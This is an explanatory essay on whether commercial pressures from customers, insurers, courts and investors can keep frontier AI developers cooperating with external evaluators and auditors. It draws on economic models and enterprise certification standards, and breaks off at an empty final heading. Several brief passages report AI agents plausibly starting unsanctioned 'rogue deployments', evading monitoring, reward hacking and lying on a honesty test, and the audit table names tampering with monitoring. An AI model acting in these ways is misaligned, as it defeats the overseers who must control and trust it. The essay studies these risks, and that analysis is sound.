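# Commercial incentives that could sustain AI developer cooperation with external oversight

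## What cooperation with external oversight means, and why it might or might not pay

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It defines a developer as any company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what one can do. This excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model.

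External oversight is the testing, inspection or review of a developer's models and practices by people the developer does not employ. Little of it is compulsory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that both laws leave companies to check their own compliance. The European Union's code of practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not specify what that means in practice, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

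Cooperation here means the access, information, time, and freedom to publish that a developer grants beyond what the law requires. It includes the promise six American companies made to the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, because the pledges remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Developers grant more today than they did in 2023, and far more money now depends on their models. It is an open question whether that money will keep them cooperating.

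### Who does the overseeing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Donations pay for most of its work. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though they give it a good deal of free model usage. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, focuses on whether models deceive the people who run them.

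The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government evaluators, and both have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Commercial firms are newer to this work. In September 2026 Anthropic took on the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). People disagree about who should do it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes how critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about the science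 of testing and the independence of the testers.

An evaluation may consist only of running tests on a model. An audit is a broader, systematic check of a developer's claims and practices against stated standards, using information the public cannot see. It is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence among people outside the company that a safety claim is true.

### What a developer can concede

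If a developer refuses to cooperate, evaluators can still test its released products as any customer could. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators were working this way at the end of 2025. This approach has serious drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards on the public version hide what the model could do without them, and that usage limits can prevent evaluators from running enough trials for reliable statistics. Worse, the public already has access to any dangerous capability by the time someone finds it.

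Early access addresses that last problem, and its value depends on how much of the model evaluators can access and for how long. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can see all of the internals and train the model further. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation windows that run from under a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design a test for that model or repeat one that went wrong.

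External oversight can cover a company's documents as well as its models. In early 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Interviews with staff help outsiders judge whether a company's practice matches its documents. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

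Employee-like access goes further still. Evaluators would work inside the company, much as supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. They could watch a model in training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this access in September 2026, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). A METR team has started to receive it, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, which signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes those agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

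None of this guarantees an evaluator the freedom to publish. METR carried out its early pilots, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to reveal what it found. It later explained in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* that these pilots were not audits. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to a joint assessment in which none of them could veto the final text. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company could still redact its own non-public information or drop out silently partway through.

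An evaluator with some freedom can examine a company's claims in public. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report, and said that it expected changes to the public version of the report. But an evaluator with deep access may not be free to publish everything it finds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative in the 11-week study.

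The largest concession would be to give outsiders the power to delay or stop a model's release. None of the arrangements above includes this power. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and Anthropic describes the safety of its models as its own responsibility. Outsiders do affect releases, as the fixes after government testing show, but they do so by persuading the developer.

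### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far an outsider should rely on an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs are the group's own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through black-box access, with some non-public information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
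| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; internal safety documents; interviews across several teams | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
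| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but the auditor has relied on the company's word for nearly everything outside the test. At AAL-2, the auditor also reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model being examined is the one customers get. AAL-4 is based on a standard from arms control and should satisfy a party that expects the company to cheat. Its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

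In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They suggested, with little confidence, that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

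METR's 11-week study is hard to place on this scale. It had the duration and interviews of an AAL-2 audit, but it examined only the pace of research, not Anthropic's safety practices as a whole. It probably went deeper than anything available in January but fell short of an AAL-2 audit.

### Why larger stakes might help, and why they might hurt

The argument that cooperation with oversight can pay rests on the spread of AI into hospitals, banks and government departments. While few businesses depended on AI, few people outside the developers had much reason to check safety claims. In Brundage and colleagues' version of the argument, a business choosing a model cannot inspect it properly and would rather rely on a shared audit than attempt its own. It also fears that a court may one day find its choice negligent, and an audit is evidence of reasonable care. Insurers want data before they will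 price the risk, and investors have seen how one accident, such as Three Mile Island, can set back a whole industry.

If enough of these parties favour developers who can prove their claims, accepting external oversight becomes a competitive advantage. Without proof, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less, a market failure that economists call adverse selection. Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. An external evaluator can examine that material and report a conclusion, which gives developers another reason to cooperate.

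This case calls for some caution because several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models or would use audits to sell insurance, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. But they do not claim that markets will be enough. They observe that some developers put little weight on business customers, or on releasing products at all, and that others may see a short-term gain in cutting corners.

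Gallagher expects the same rising stakes to have the opposite effect. A company that pauses loses ground to competitors that do not, so the pressure to weaken safety commitments grows with the money involved. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026.

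Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable calls under this pressure. The episode concerned a promise Anthropic made about its own conduct, not access for outsiders, so it bears on oversight only by analogy. The analogy seems fairly close, though, because an evaluator who finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold creates the same expensive problem.

The auditor's fee is too small to be the obstacle. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year, which would cover the most expensive AAL-1 audit in about 15 minutes. Charnock and colleagues describe more serious obstacles. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and one who serves several developers can unintentionally pass know-how between them. Long evaluations occupy staff and can interfere with a release schedule. A worrying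 result may become public. Most of these problems grow with the value of a lead over competitors, and Anthropic said it made its redactions in the 11-week study to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

Charnock and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic. They reason that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often submit to assessments that no law requires. But this shows only that developers have found the present, mostly shallow kind of oversight worthwhile. It is weak evidence that they would feel the same about a white-box evaluation that delays a major launch by a month.

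The two arguments are compatible. Larger stakes could make small concessions more attractive and large ones less so. There would then be more evaluators and published reviews, but nobody outside the company would gain the power to delay a model.

### Three questions for each commercial force

Customers, government buyers, insurers, courts, the public, investors and employees could each push developers to cooperate with external oversight, and the same test applies to all of them.

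1. **Is the force observed today, or only proposed?** An insurer that already refuses to cover a developer without an audit is evidence. A policy paper recommending that insurers do so is not, and a good deal of the hopeful literature consists of recommendations.

2. **Does it reach severe risks at the developer, or only ordinary product quality?** Severe risks include help with building weapons, theft of a model, and loss of control over AI agents that the company uses internally. METR concluded that in early 2026 the agents inside four leading developers could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission. A business buying a chatbot for its help desk would have no way to see this, and may only be asking whether the chatbot gives correct answers and keeps customer data private.

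3. **Would it hold when it conflicts with a launch date?** In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. To pass this part of the test, a commercial force would have to make such a release cost the company more than waiting.

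## The economics of letting outsiders verify safety claims

A customer can find out within an hour how well a model writes code, but has almost no way to find out how carefully the developer tested it for dangerous behaviour, or whether its safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. Economists have studied markets with hidden quality since 1970. One of their results predicts that careless sellers will drive out careful ones, while another predicts that careful sellers will voluntarily prove their quality.

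### Hidden quality and adverse selection

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained adverse selection with used cars. Owners know whether their car is good or a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers do not, so both kinds sell at the same price. In an example from *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), buyers would pay $2,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a lemon, while owners would accept $1,600 and $800, so every sale could benefit both sides. But if half the cars are lemons, buyers will pay only $1,500. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000 or less. With these numbers, good cars disappear from the market once lemons make up more than 40% of the total.

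Akerlof argues that buyers judge each seller by the market average. A seller who improves quality raises that average slightly, and most of the benefit goes to competitors.

This account applies to safety claims with one change. Owners of good cars leave the market, but a careful developer will probably stay, because it also sells capability, which customers can judge for themselves. It will probably spend less on the safety work that nobody rewards. Adverse selection would then reduce how much models are tested, but not how many are produced.

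Akerlof noted that institutions such as guarantees and brand names arise to counter buyers' uncertainty about quality. A brand lets customers punish a bad seller by buying elsewhere next time, which works well for hamburgers but less well for products whose failures are rare and disastrous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns that if customers wait for safety failures before judging a product, the failure they learn from may be irreversible.

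Independent testing can begin before an accident happens. In 1894 American fire insurers founded the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee. According to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), the testing let good manufacturers distinguish themselves from inferior competitors.

### Why good sellers might disclose anyway

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described how voluntary disclosure can spread through a whole market, a process economists call unravelling.

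Suppose, as an invented example, that ten developers have safety scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and that each can prove its score at no cost. Customers who know nothing about a developer assume the average, which is 55, so the five developers above 55 gain by publishing their scores. Customers then realise that the silent developers average only 30, and the ones with scores of 40 and 50 publish to avoid being judged by that average. The average of the remaining three is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, and then the developer with 20 does too. Only the developer with 10 has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can now infer from its silence that it is the worst.

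As Autor points out, the difference between this happy outcome and the market for lemons is whether sellers have a credible way to disclose, and what it costs them. The full result needs several conditions, and frontier AI falls short on all of them:

- Outsiders must be able to verify quality. They can do this for some capabilities, but a basic audit confirms little else.
- Verification must be cheap. Autor imagines paintings worth up to $100,000 to their owners and half as much again to buyers. If an appraisal costs $5,000, it does not pay for paintings worth less than $10,000 to their owners, and these go unsold. A modest cost therefore silences only the weakest sellers. A large one would silence good sellers too, and buyers could no longer infer much from silence.
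- Sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must know that they do. Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers are uninformed, bad sellers can stay silent and pass for one of them. Askell and colleagues argue that even people who understand an AI system in detail may find its safety extremely hard to measure.
- Buyers must notice silence and hold it against the seller. This is difficult when, as Brundage and colleagues found, developers sometimes publish test results without naming the evaluator.
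- Buyers must broadly agree on what counts as better. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, even a high-quality firm may choose to reveal nothing, and this can happen when disclosure is free.

The third condition is probably the most troublesome, because a developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous can honestly say so and may prefer not to find out.

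Dranove and Jin's review, which concentrates on healthcare, education and finance, found that unravelling, where sellers disclose their quality because buyers would take silence as a bad sign, often fails to happen in practice. But their account of American hospitals suggests that a few large buyers can substitute for it by making accreditation a condition of payment. Many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at a hospital that the industry's own accreditation body has not approved, so patients do not have to infer quality from a hospital's silence.

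### The developer's calculation

A developer that cares only about profit will accept an outside check if:

**gains in sales + insurance + expected liability + hiring > costs of access + leaks + delay + expected bad findings**

Each term is the change that results from accepting the check. The insurance gain, for example, is what the developer saves on premiums by accepting it. The last term is the chance of a bad finding multiplied by its cost in lost business, repairs and legal exposure.

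Askell and colleagues analyse AI developers as if they cared only about profit. They treat this as a worst case, because the people who run and staff these companies usually do not want to hurt anyone.

The gain in sales comes from customers who hesitate to buy something they cannot assess. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe this uncertainty as a major barrier to the use of AI in large companies. Some AI providers, they report, have promised customers unlimited cover against legal losses to keep up sales. They express a buyer's view of an AI investment with a standard formula:

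**risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation**

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the return is, and λ (lambda) measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital with a λ of 1 expects a model to be worth $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $4 million (these figures are also invented). The uncertainty reduces the model's value to the hospital to $6 million. If an audit halves the uncertainty, the value rises to $8 million, and the hospital would pay up to $2 million more for the same model.

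Tomei and colleagues want governments to make more use of four market mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. Like Anthropic, they see audits as a way to check what a company cannot safely publish. Their case studies come from other industries, such as commercial property and oil, so their argument about AI rests mostly on analogy. They also observe that customers are less willing to pay for assurance during periods of hype, which is a problem for their proposal because that is when customers are adopting AI fastest.

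In the next example, also invented, an audit brings the developer $100 million in extra sales, saves it $5 million on insurance and $20 million in expected liability, and makes hiring easier, which is worth $10 million. Giving the auditor access costs $15 million, and for simplicity, leaks and bad findings cost nothing. The last two columns show what happens if every term doubles.

| $ million | Gains | Costs | Gains, doubled | Costs, doubled |
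|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit that cannot delay the launch | 135 | 15 | 270 | 30 |
| Audit expected to cause a delay costing 200 | 135 | 215 | 270 | 430 |

The developer accepts the first audit and refuses the second. It would refuse the first as well only if leaks and bad findings cost more than $120 million.

Doubling the developer's revenue changes neither decision, because the two largest terms, extra sales and delay costs, grow in proportion to revenue. Extra sales are 1% of revenue and delay costs are 2%, whether the developer earns $10 billion or $20 billion a year. This casts doubt on the hope that growing commercial stakes will strengthen oversight on their own.

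Growth helps only if the gains rise faster than the costs. This could happen if a larger share of customers refused to buy unaudited models, or if evaluators learned to work faster. Growth could also make things worse if competitors were so close that a month's delay lost customers permanently, because the cost of delay would then rise faster than revenue.

The developer's decision also depends on how likely a delay is. Suppose the auditor can stop a launch, but the developer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance of this. The expected cost of delay is then $50 million, total costs are $65 million, and the developer accepts. With these numbers, it would accept at any probability below 60%. A developer that is confident in its model might therefore agree to a check that could stop a release, while one that expected to fail would refuse. Developers would also accept a quick audit that rarely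 blocks a launch much more readily than a slow one that delays every launch.

Customers who cannot tell a thorough safety audit from a superficial one will not pay a developer more for the thorough one, so a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to buy the superficial one. "The Market for Lemons" describes the same problem in used car sales, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones.

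In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically. They assume that the tools and staff needed for good auditing cost more than AI companies will pay, so auditors do poor work without public support. A flat subsidy does not help if the government cannot tell good auditors from bad. Rewarding auditors for each violation they catch is also a mistake, because companies behave well when they face a good auditor, which leaves it with nothing to catch. Bova and colleagues would instead pay every auditor except those later shown to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

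### What the calculation leaves out

The developer counts only the costs and benefits that reach it. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. If a terrorist used a model to help build a weapon, the victims would also be outside the transaction. Customers have little reason to pay extra to protect them, and the expected return in Tomei and colleagues' formula does not include the benefit of protecting them unless someone deliberately adds it.

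Courts can make a company pay for some harm to strangers, so the company has a reason to count that harm as expected liability. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $500 million, or 5% of the expected damage. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to extreme risks for this reason. The problem is greatest for the severe risks that external oversight is supposed to catch.

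Competitors also share a reputation. Brundage and colleagues write that after the 2008 milk scandal in China, distrust spread to other companies and could persist for years. An accident at one AI developer might similarly spread distrust to the others. If it cost five developers $10 billion each, the one that could have prevented it would have weighed only its own $10 billion loss when deciding whether to do so. A careless developer free-rides, benefiting from the careful ones' good record without contributing to it.

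Industries sometimes police themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the chemical industry. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator could monitor it and impose real penalties. A shared reputation may be enough to get such a scheme started, but the comparison suggests that members need another incentive to comply.

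Brundage and colleagues do not rely on markets alone, partly because if only some companies accept audits, those companies bear the costs while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. They also doubt that market pressure can do much in a young industry where profits may be years away. Market pressure should increase as developers come to depend on paying customers, but it will still have little effect on a developer that does not prioritize selling products, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc.

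One proposal is to add government requirements, starting with audits of AI systems that public bodies buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence. Its proponents see a general legal mandate as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak, but accept that it could burden companies without making anyone safer.

### When rivals face the same choice

A developer's best decision also depends on what its competitors do. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed this with a simple game. In their terms, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety on the understanding that its rivals will do the same, which is different from giving outsiders access. The table shows invented payoffs for one developer.

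| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

The developer earns 2 more by cutting corners, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both cut corners and each earns 4 instead of the 10 each would earn if neither did.

If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, the developer should be careful when:

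**10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*)**

No value of *p* satisfies this. But suppose customers or courts punish a company that cuts corners while its rival does not, reducing its payoff from 12 to 7. Being careful is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 40%.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that favor cooperation, and each corresponds to part of this inequality. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they are confident that others will too (a high *p*), gain a lot when everyone is careful (the 10), lose little when they are careful alone (the 2), gain little by cutting corners alone (the 12), and suffer when everyone cuts corners (the 4).

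Outside verification can improve two of these. It makes cutting corners less profitable because others are more likely to notice, and it raises *p* because a developer that cannot see inside a rival's laboratory can still read an evaluator's report. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up in small steps, each waiting for the others to follow, so that nobody risks much at any stage.

They present this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. It assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first to market, but in some industries later entrants do better. Their game also has a single round, whereas real developers interact repeatedly and can punish a rival that breaks an understanding. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race each other to the bottom on safety, and think the most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have already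 made failure expensive.

Bova and colleagues modelled a race between AI companies. If skipping safety work makes a company 50% faster and there is no effective auditing, their equations imply that the companies as a group would be better off working safely once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33%, but that competition favours safe companies only when the risk exceeds about 78%. They call the range between these figures a "dilemma zone". The percentages are so high partly because the model counts only the companies' own gains and losses. If it also counted harm to the public, safety would be worthwhile at much lower risks, but the companies would still behave the same way.

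### Do developers learn anything from outsiders?

Some sceptics doubt that outside checks offer developers much. Developers look hardest for the faults that cost them money, and they know their own systems far better than an outsider could. For example, they have a strong incentive to look for reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the task properly, because it can ruin an expensive training run. On this view, outside checks are least useful to developers in the areas they already know well.

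Companies with excellent security teams still hire outsiders to break into their systems, because people who work together tend to share blind spots. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who has worked with several developers can recognise a problem that is new to one of them. Government evaluators have also found faults before release that internal teams had missed, and developers then fixed them. This evidence supports outside testing of safeguards more than outside help with training, where the developer's advantage over outsiders is probably larger.

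The objection also leaves out the other reason to accept a check, which is to convince somebody else. In the example of the ten developers, each knew its own score perfectly, and nine still published. A developer that already knows its safeguards work learns little from an audit, but it may win a customer by proving that they work.

The sceptics have a stronger case when a risk affects neither training nor sales. One example is the risk that AI agents inside a company could evade its monitoring. Few customers would think to ask about this, and a developer may have studied it much less than reward hacking. An evaluator could teach the company a great deal about it, but the company has little commercial reason to invite one in.

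## What business customers ask for

Companies often get frontier models through another firm rather than directly from the developer. A hospital might buy a note-taking tool from a software firm, which rents the underlying model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The hospital questions the software firm, which may not question the developer. Customers like this can push developers towards external oversight only if the firms in between pass on their demands.

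### The questionnaire

Large companies usually begin by sending a prospective supplier a list of questions. Sneider (2026), in *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, condenses several standard questionnaires into 20 questions. Four concern the customer's data: whether the supplier will train models on it, where it is stored, how long the supplier keeps it, and who else receives it. Sneider considers the training question the most consequential. Most of the others cover accuracy, bias, protection against hackers, record-keeping and responsibility when something goes wrong. One covers certifications and independent audits. None covers whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or whether outsiders have tested it for that.

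The list summarises published templates, so a particular bank may well ask for more, but it suggests that buyers want evidence. According to Sneider, a supplier that writes "we follow industry best practices" fails, while one that provides an audit report, a plan for handling incidents and the results of its bias tests will usually pass. Buyers also expect a model card, a document describing a model's training data, intended use, performance and limitations. Frontier developers often include the results of dangerous capability tests in their model cards, so a customer may receive these results without asking.

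Sneider estimates that a supplier with 200 to 500 employees needs 90 days and $30,000 to $50,000 to prepare everything required to pass a business customer's review. Even AAL-1, the most basic audit of a frontier developer, would cost about ten times as much.

### Three certificates

A supplier with hundreds of customers can save time by hiring an auditor once and showing everyone the result. Sneider describes SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) as the certification that buyers most commonly require. It is a report, usually by an accountancy firm, on how well a company protects its customers' information. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. A Type 1 report covers whether suitable controls exist on a given date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months.

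SOC 2 auditors can examine five areas: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists all but processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately. Of the five, that area is probably the closest to a check on whether a model gives correct answers. OpenAI provides the full reports to customers with an account on its compliance website.

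ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibility, keeps a register of risks, records its tests and tries to improve. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) warns that the standard "does not certify a model as safe." In principle, a company could release a dangerous model and keep its certificate, as long as it had followed its documented process for assessing the danger.

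Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. Its *Voluntary commitments* calls such certifications "independent validation of our risk frameworks." This is fair if it means that an outsider confirmed that the frameworks exist and that staff maintain them, but a customer could easily take it to mean that an outsider found the safeguards strong enough.

AIUC-1 is a newer, more technical standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 deal with a company's controls and procedures, but AIUC-1 also includes test attacks on a working agent. An auditor reviews the agent's safeguards once a year, and AIUC tests at least every three months whether the agent invents facts, leaks data or takes unauthorised actions.

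Holders of AIUC-1 certification include companies that build products on top of models. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, already had SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (Harvey, 2026) explains that good governance does not show whether a model will leak data or obey a malicious prompt, and reports that Harvey's product went through more than 3,000 tests without a critical failure. KPMG put one of its own agent platforms through more than 900 tests (KPMG, 2026). The financial software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

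AIUC-1 may spread faster now that the AICPA has become a partner. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 review, so a software company could add AIUC-1 to an audit it already has to arrange.

| Certificate | What the auditor checks | Listed by OpenAI and Anthropic? | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Protection of customers' data | Both | Whether the model itself is dangerous |
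| ISO/IEC 42001 | The process for managing AI risks | Both | Whether the resulting safeguards are good enough |
| AIUC-1 | The safeguards and behaviour of a particular agent | Neither | Whether the developer tested the underlying model properly |

### How severe risks drop out

Most of these checks apply to products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for businesses and schools, six of which fall under all three of the data protection audits it tracks. A list of products doesn't include models still in training or the agents that OpenAI's own staff use. The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its models as well as its products, but it concerns how OpenAI manages them.

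AIUC-1 has one requirement on cyberattacks and another on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results, and blocking or monitoring users who seem to be planning an attack is optional. The full standard accompanies AIUC's July 2026 response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

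AIUC-1 requires outside experts to check every three months whether an agent strays into subjects it was not built for, such as politics or healthcare. For weapons, a more serious risk, it accepts the developer's own assurances. This is reasonable for a certificate holder such as a legal software company, which has no biologists and knows far less about the model than the developer does. But it leaves the assessment of weapons risk to the developer, the company that outsiders were supposed to be checking.

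Certificate holders must also investigate the companies that supply their models. AIUC suggests assessing these suppliers on data handling, protection of personal information, security and legal compliance. Holders do not have to check whether an outside evaluator examined the model before release.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that a supplier decides which agent to certify and that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the safety and misuse requirements. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools and model versions the auditor covered. Even a careful buyer who did this would learn only about the product, not about its developer.

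AIUC observes that an assessment of the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled." For example, whether a bank's payments agent might send money to the wrong account depends on the permissions, spending limits and human approvals the bank has set up, so METR's opinion of the underlying model would not settle the question. Even an excellent outside evaluation would leave the bank with most of its own checking to do, which limits what the bank would pay for one.

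AIUC recommends that regulators and industry work towards pooled assurance of developers, in which many customers rely on the same review. This resembles the shared audit that Brundage and colleagues hope for. Pooled reviews are still only a recommendation, and AIUC acknowledges that it would profit from wider use of outside assurance.

### The contract, and a dispute over stored conversations

Once customers are satisfied with a supplier's evidence, they negotiate terms. Sneider reports that they want a contractual promise that the supplier will not train on their data, and technical measures to enforce it. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default. Data terms caused the most visible conflict between frontier developers and their customers in 2026.

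In June, Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. An adviser whose firm works closely with Anthropic, quoted anonymously in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". A month later, the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that frontier developers could absorb their know-how. Both companies have products of their own to sell, but the fear was evidently widespread.

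OpenAI saw an opportunity in August and reminded businesses that it offers zero data retention, under which it does not store their conversations. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which adds some storage but lets customers hold the data themselves.

This is good evidence that business customers can put pressure on a frontier developer, and that a competitor will respond within weeks. But the customers were pushing against a practice that can help with safety. A developer that stores conversations for a month can search them for signs of a cyberattack, which it can't do if it deletes them immediately. When privacy conflicted with the ability to investigate misuse, these customers chose privacy. Their concern was reasonable, and OpenAI's new feature may satisfy both needs.

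Advice to buyers follows similar priorities. The consultant Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, recommends settling five things in advance:

- how a critical supplier would cope with losing its leaders
- how the customer could move to another supplier
- limits on price rises at renewal
- who is accountable for an agent's actions, with audit trails kept in-house
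- written measures of success

The "proof" in the title mostly means evidence that the product will be worth its price, and the list does not include an outside safety evaluation.

### Renewal

Customers have more bargaining power before they sign a contract. "After you sign, you are asking your vendor for a favor," Sweeney writes, and the next good opportunity to negotiate comes at renewal. By then the vendor may have replaced the model several times. AIUC recommends that banks reassess the affected parts of a system whenever the model, its provider or its safety settings change. Zeltser suggests asking for the latest quarterly test results, because an AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

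External evaluations of frontier models quickly go out of date. A customer that cared about them would need a contract requiring an outside test of each new model before the supplier switched to it. The AIUC-1 standard could be a starting point, since it requires certificate holders to name someone to approve a change of model. It does not require that person to ask for an outside evaluation, but adding that requirement would be a small step.

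### What buyers say and what they do

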